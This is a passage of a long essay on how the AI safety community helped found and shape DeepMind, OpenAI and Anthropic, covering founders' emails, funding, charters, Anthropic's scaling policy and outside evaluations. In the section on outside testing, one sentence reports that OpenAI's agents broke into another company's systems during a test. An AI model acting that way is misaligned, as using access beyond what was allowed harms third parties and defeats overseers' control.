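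The founders then spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make them more independent. They had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company, they relied on Google for money and computers, and Page had handed the running of Google to Sundar Pichai, who the LessWrong review suggests was slower to see how far AI might go. Relations between Pichai and Hassabis were tense by about 2017. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting the founders' request, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Hassabis ran the combined lab, but it was a central part of Google's effort to catch up with ChatGPT.

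Millicosm's *Book Review* calls the oversight plan a complete failure, and it is hard to disagree. The review notes that DeepMind no longer has such a committee and that Google sells military technology to the government. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. In *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, Sen (2026) reports that employees had described delayed models, a series of departures and a bitter internal fight over defence contracts. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab and reports directly to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive.

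## OpenAI: a lab founded to compete with DeepMind

Sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk the email in which he doubted that anyone could stop AI and hoped that somebody other than Google would build it first. Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), an investor in young start-ups. The email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court documents, also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. He suggested that a non-profit hold the technology on the world's behalf, with staff paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Hassabis had also pictured something like the Manhattan Project, but he had wanted a single project with no competitors.

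Altman and Musk knew the AI risk community's arguments. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* notes that both had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. That June, Altman suggested five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Open Philanthropy's funder, Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He also had a letter about regulation, but wanted to start the lab before releasing it.

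### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's founding when he testified in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in April 2026. He said he had once asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that he wanted to create an open-source non-profit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. He also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, and said Page never spoke to him again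 after that.

Musk was recalling a private conversation from more than a decade earlier. He also had a reason to make the founding sound principled, because the case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose. Emails from the time confirm that he feared Google and DeepMind, but they are more about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

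Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind at the time, called most of what the emails contain about the lab "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said the people at DeepMind were simply scientists trying to do good things with intelligence, and that they had opened their labs to the people who wrote the emails.

### Bidding for researchers

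By November 2015, Greg Brockman, another founder, had drafted OpenAI's launch announcement. He wanted the lab to enter the field as a neutral group and to get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". The planned funding figure was $100 million. Musk replied that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He actually contributed $38 million over the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

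On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. He told Musk that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference, and proposed raising everybody's pay. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers.

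Two months later, Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk told Brockman to go higher. He wrote that without the best people, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

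Three days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" at OpenAI and a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be a sensible rule for one company, but if two competitors follow it, each speeds up to match a rival it has overestimated.

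These emails are unusually direct evidence of race dynamics, but they don't show how much faster AI advanced as a result. OpenAI's hires from Google only moved people from one lab to the other. Any speedup more likely came gradually, as higher pay drew more people into AI research and a second well-known lab tried to prove itself.

### Should AI be open?

At its launch, OpenAI promised to share its work widely so that no single company would own advanced AI. Six days later, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in the AI risk community, objected in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that publishing the designs would stop any one owner from gaining too much power if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But if AI improved abruptly and was hard to control, everybody would have the same designs, and the most careless person would be the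 first to use them at full power.

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to the essay. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He was using an argument from the AI risk community against a rival that also justified itself by the dangers of AI. Earlier releases of the email hid the sender's name, but the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names Hassabis.

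Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed with the essay that if AI took off suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup".

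Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but Sutskever's reply conceded his point. It also weakened the case for having founded OpenAI. A lab that publishes everything might prevent a monopoly, while a lab that plans to keep its most powerful work to itself mostly adds a second owner. (OpenAI didn't hide this plan completely. When a fact-checker from Wired asked in March 2016 whether it was giving away all its research, Brockman's proposed answer was that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.)

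### Why OpenAI needed billions

In early 2016, Sutskever thought that AI mainly lacked ideas and that top people mattered more than large computer clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In July he asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600 and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

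Donations on that scale seemed out of reach. OpenAI (2024), a timeline the company published in response to Musk's lawsuit, reports that he and the other founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company. Musk also forwarded an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course, and that year Altman raised China in a pitch to US officials.

Within two years, the founders fell out over who would be in charge. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and to be chief executive. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so they objected to a structure that would let Musk create one. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk called the email the final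 straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

In January 2018, Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, added that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might also be helping Google for free, because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. This had already happened on a small scale when DeepMind used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run an obstacle course, as Sutskever had reported with some pride.

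Karpathy and Musk thought OpenAI should join Tesla, but Brockman argued for expanding the lab instead. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre, and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He may well have been sincere about giving up such a race, but he budgeted only for making OpenAI large enough to win it.

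Musk left the board in February 2018. In an email that December, he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. In the unredacted version, which PC Gamer quotes, he lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested the same year. In October 2020, months after GPT-3, Altman still wrote that OpenAI couldn't come close to matching DeepMind without many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails.

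### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. An advisory jury in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims.

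The trial ended without a ruling on whether the founders had broken a promise. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that Musk vowed to appeal, although the judge thought the evidence for the jury's finding was substantial. Even a full ruling would have added little to an account of the race, since the dispute was over what OpenAI owed its donors, so the documents are more useful here than the verdict. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that they show people seeking power rather than acting from love of humanity. That is a fair reading of the struggle in 2017, but it is harder to apply to the emails in which Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, their main donor, rather than let him control AGI.

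### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Much of the charge against the AI risk community rests on a grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in March 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it wished. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

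Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to do so, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment and future policy. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for spreading AI widely, citing Alexander's essay, but was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

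Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the one it made to MIRI later that year. It justified the size on the grounds that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. This reasoning applied the argument for building AGI first to a donor's choice of what to fund.

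Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued against the grant within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so the real benefit to OpenAI must have been the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Critics could also point to personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

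Hoffman was probably right about the endorsement, but he seems to have underrated the money. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding, yet its best-known donor gave $38 million, not much more than Open Philanthropy. Sutskever's plan for 5,000 GPUs would have cost at most $17 million or $18 million in its first year, so $10 million was a serious contribution to a lab of that size. The money didn't create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old and had other donors, and it was soon small beside the billions OpenAI raised from companies.

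It is uncertain how much influence the board seat gave Karnofsky. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, passed on Altman's report that "Holden was irked" by the plan for a for-profit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this to be Karnofsky, who had apparently floated a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. The message is secondhand, and Karnofsky hadn't committed to anything, but if it is accurate, he used his position to resist the change, without success. He was still on the board in March 2019 when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. He may have helped to get the profit cap or to keep the non-profit in control, but there would be little evidence if he had talked colleagues out of something worse.

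The community has since gained another board seat. Christiano, now one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined the non-profit's board in September 2026, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, which suspects the appointment was a public relations move. Only he and one other of the board's eleven members don't also sit on the company's board.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

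In principle, this goes straight at the problem of the extra team. A newcomer that will stand down near the end adds much less pressure than one that will fight to the finish, provided that its rivals believe it. But the promise has gaps:

- OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI.
- The clause does not apply to a careless rival, which is the kind that gives a cautious lab the strongest reason to race.
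- If several labs are roughly level, none of them is clearly ahead of OpenAI, so it never has to stop.

The charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab at the cutting edge will rarely be far enough behind for the first commitment to apply.

The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although some reports suggest that OpenAI has dropped it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) required the new for-profit to publish the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the clause. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve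 serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, welcomes the requirement that OpenAI keep its charter published and counts it as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It also points out that the clause isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI took the charter down, but it is much less clear that they could force OpenAI to help a competitor.

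OpenAI has discussed joining a rival at least once. The trial confirmed that it met Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, in the days after its board removed Altman. But the talks arose from a leadership crisis, and there is no sign that anyone thought Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

### The founders' defence

OpenAI's founders have always said they were trying to spread power. Altman testified in 2026 that they started the lab partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". In 2016 Brockman wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders chose a non-profit because they wanted an alternative that didn't answer to shareholders.

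The failure of DeepMind's oversight plan gives this defence some support. Without OpenAI, Google might have held an even larger lead, with little outside check on what it did. But OpenAI's founding helped cause the plan to fail.

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 model implies that a second lab is more dangerous if it is founded out of distrust, because hostile teams cut back further on safety. Musk's emails about DeepMind are very hostile. But the model counts only disasters as harm, so it leaves out the founders' main fear, that one company would control a working AGI. How people judge the founding of OpenAI will depend largely on which danger they think is greater.

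The non-profit half of the defence has held up worse. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had changed its structure "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies", which it had helped to create. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Musk had founded a competing lab, xAI. Power over AI is more widely spread than it would be if Google had no serious rivals, but the companies that hold it each need enormous amounts of capital.

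In OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence but still defended competition, writing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Both views go back to OpenAI's first years, when its founders wanted a rival to Google and a way to stop racing with it.

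## Anthropic: a lab founded by people who left OpenAI over safety

By the end of 2020, some of OpenAI's senior staff no longer trusted the company with AGI, just as its founders had not trusted Google. After a bitter dispute with the company's leaders, Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela, the vice-president of safety and policy, and they founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Several of the group had led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that came before ChatGPT.

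The AI risk community clearly helped create Anthropic. The founders and their first lead investor feared an AI catastrophe, and prominent people in the community encouraged engineers to apply. People disagree about whether the company makes the world safer.

### The first investors

In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. The sum was more than fifty times what Thiel's firm had first paid for nearly half of DeepMind, and about four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

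Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders, too, were well known enough to raise money without him, and might even have got better terms from venture capitalists. As he understands it, they didn't want such investors' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy. He acknowledges that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped them recruit. If he is right, the community's money mainly let Anthropic wait longer before it had to sell anything.

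Anthropic's next round, in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. The lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to effective altruism. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares when the company was already well under way, a point Tallinn has made to correct people who list Bankman-Fried among its first backers. The shares gave FTX no formal say in how Anthropic was run, but the money paid for a great deal of computing at a company of about 40 people. It is harder to be sure that somebody else would have supplied this money, since few investors were putting half a billion dollars into language models before ChatGPT. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

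### Why a safety company builds powerful models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's thinking. It mainly argues that safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a judge. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people with access to them could prove it.

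The company also hoped to influence other developers and start a race to the top on safety. If safety methods made models more useful to customers, its rivals would have a commercial reason to invest in them. Anthropic also planned to let an outside organisation test its models, and to publish commitments not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it could meet safety standards.

Anthropic's plans for informing governments depended on how hard alignment proved to be. If alignment was practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI from being developed. It wrote that it should act as though alignment might be practically impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

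Anthropic recognised that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and it described weighing that risk against falling far behind as a balancing act. The research argument alone requires only a model near the frontier, not the best model in the world or a product for sale. The need for money is much of the reason to go further, because each generation of models costs more to train and, as OpenAI had already discovered, a company with nothing to sell will struggle to pay for the next one.

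### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying AI risk. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. His defence of working at Anthropic is one of the most careful, though he accepts much of the case against it.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could cause the disaster, and that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify the risk, so the only good reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might do it anyway. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of these companies to try.

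Carlsmith joined because he thinks a frontier lab can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Such a lab can study alignment on the latest models and share the results, show the public when models behave alarmingly, set an example for the industry and support suitable regulation. He expects these benefits to outweigh the company's contribution to race dynamics, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

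In a footnote he adds that anyone who tries this should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. That could change the answer a lot. They might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful or faster, or gone to work for governments.

Carlsmith also explains why he doesn't want Anthropic to shut down on its own. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might hold back in the hope that similar companies will reason the same way, but he thinks some of Anthropic's competitors intend to keep going whatever anyone else does. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if they don't, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing good when that would cripple its business.

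One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for not taking the job, and another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. A third asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he tried to leave the race. That depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. One commenter believed that the trust has controlled three of the five board seats since November 2024, so investors alone can't dismiss Amodei, although a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust's terms first.

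Carlsmith was deciding whether to join Anthropic, not whether to found it. His reasons could be sound even if founding the company was a mistake, because by 2025 it had already added to the competition.

### What early backers thought Anthropic had promised

Several people recall Dario Amodei telling them that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The accounts differ in detail and in how directly we have them:

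- Moskovitz, an investor in the first round, came away believing that Anthropic had committed itself not to advance the frontier in any meaningful way.
- Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move before catching up.
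- Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who invested in the second round, had the same impression as Moskovitz, according to a critic of the company.
- Some Anthropic employees later said that holding back had been the company's practice for a while and never a policy or commitment.

The critics cite no written promise. In Anthropic's own publications, *Core views on AI safety* comes closest to one. It said the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time the essay appeared in March 2023, the company had begun to release Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

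Holding Claude back was a sacrifice, because Anthropic might have started the AI boom itself, a few months before OpenAI did with ChatGPT, if it had released Claude in the summer of 2022. Its early caution was therefore probably sincere, and probably delayed the boom a little.

That changed in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models then available. Some people in the community doubted that it moved the frontier much, but later versions plainly did, and by 2026 Claude was among the most capable AI systems.

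Carlsmith distinguishes breaking a promise from benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gave way. The evidence fits the second better, but that doesn't fully clear the company. Moskovitz and Gwern spoke to Amodei separately and heard much the same thing, so they probably weren't just listening carelessly. Amodei was raising money and recruiting from people who cared a great deal about this. If he knew that they had taken a description of current practice for a commitment, he should have corrected them and told them when the practice changed.

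### What rivals copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each would require. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

No company had published such a policy before. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that lawmakers drew on them for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws may matter more than the other companies' policies, because a competitor can't opt out of a law when it becomes inconvenient.

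It is less clear how much credit Anthropic deserves. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's board, had worked out the basic idea with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they were pitching it in 2023. If Anthropic hadn't adopted it first, another company might have. Critics also complain that Anthropic has tried to weaken tougher bills, including California's SB 1047. Anthropic eventually said it could support the diluted version of that bill.

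A published policy is also much easier to copy than an expensive precaution. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says the policy did have some effect there. He believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is defending his own project, but the account is specific and plausible. The number of policies doesn't show whether the other eleven changed anything comparable at other companies.

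Outside testing is a more recent case. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. About a month later, OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as assessors that would work inside the company. The timing suggests that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, but OpenAI also had its own reason to bring in assessors. That July, its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

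### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that no longer included the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare the two versions in detail. These are the main differences:

| Situation | Earlier versions | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions aren't ready for the next level | Pause development and release | Publish an assessment of the risk and the reasons for going ahead |
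| Rivals take fewer precautions | Start with strong precautions, and perhaps weaken them | Start with weaker ones, and strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Hostile states may try to steal the model | Stronger security at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |

The company kept its existing safeguards. It also began publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including powerful ones it uses only internally.

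In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

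Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave further reasons. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the highest thresholds within two years. At that point the old policy seemed to require security strong enough to stop hackers working for governments, which he thought impossible in that time without slowing down drastically or pausing, potentially for years. He also felt the pledge put pressure on staff to conclude a model was not dangerous, because the opposite finding could have harmed the company so much, though he didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

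The pledge had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent precautions. But many people had taken the pledge as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One critic recalls that when he asked employees about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, they told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

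*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

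Karnofsky's reasons are good for a company in Anthropic's position, but they damage the theory on which its founders built it. In the economic models that favour a careful newcomer, the newcomer must commit to caution in a way its rivals believe. Anthropic has now said it can't make the most important commitment alone. It can still set an example in less demanding ways, such as publishing reports, and ask governments to bind everybody. Williams and Freund think it has pushed for regulation less than its own argument implies it should.

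### "Moderate accelerationists"

In September 2025, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI risk community, argued that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He accused them of two especially harmful acts: rapidly scaling up language models while at OpenAI, and founding a supposedly safety-first company that competed on capabilities. In his view, each act brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it. He also said Anthropic had drifted from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models through Amazon and to the military.

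Ellen acknowledged that his essay was not a balanced analysis. He left out the details of Anthropic's safety research because he thought it had produced no breakthrough and that nobody could control AGI well enough to stay safe. His argument largely depends on this last assumption. If alignment is impossible, studying it on frontier models achieves almost nothing, and every month of acceleration is a loss. A reader who thinks alignment is difficult but possible has to weigh the acceleration against what the research achieves.

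An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that the essay was one-sided and that many of its factual claims were wrong. Before joining, he had written down events that would make him quit, and he added others as new issues arose, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's scaling policy. After the policy changed in 2026, another reader asked him what could still count as a violation if the company was free to rewrite the policy.

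In another reply, a commenter defended working at the frontier. If people who fear AI refuse to work on its capabilities, the people who build it will on average fear it less, and the commenter thought this mattered more than the small delay that refusing would cause. The claim is hard to test because nobody knows how long the delay would be. It also holds only if worried researchers would build AI noticeably more safely than others under the same competition.

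### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Huamani (2026) reports. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake for civilisation. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This is close to what Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

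The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He did not call the work a sham. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to make the company's products sound powerful.

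Two senior colleagues then agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic from outside the field, found such replies more shocking than the resignation.

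Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that more senior employees are generally more worried. According to Nolan, Marks also said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

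These statements are evidence about Anthropic's founding theory, though they can't show whether the company has made the race faster. Anthropic has had access to frontier models for more than five years, and its head of alignment science says the main problem remains unsolved and success is not in sight. That doesn't prove the research was a poor investment, because the problem may simply be hard. The willingness of Hubinger and Marks to say publicly that it remains unsolved also counts in the company's favour, since the theory was partly that a lab full of worried people would warn everyone else.

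Meanwhile, commercial pressure was growing. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and Nolan reports that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### Anthropic's own acceleration

By autumn 2026, AI was doing enough of Anthropic's research to speed up the company's progress. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

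Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust. The company said that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up, which fits its old reluctance to publish capabilities research.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy's February version defined that threshold as a model able to compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. METR measured its doubling against a later period, so the two assessments are not directly comparable.

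Under the February version, once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it must start ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish a report that at least one independent expert has reviewed. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, but it had already dropped the pledge to pause in February. The earlier policy used the same measure, two years of progress in one year, for its highest level of automated research. If that policy had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to provide the security that Karnofsky thought it could not achieve in time, pause, or invoke the policy's exception for less careful rivals.

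## How safety research and recruitment strengthened the labs

People who feared AI did some of the work that made the labs' products succeed, years before AI systems did much of the labs' research. Richard Ngo argues this at length in his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization". Pessimization is his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. He designed the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, according to *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan 2022).

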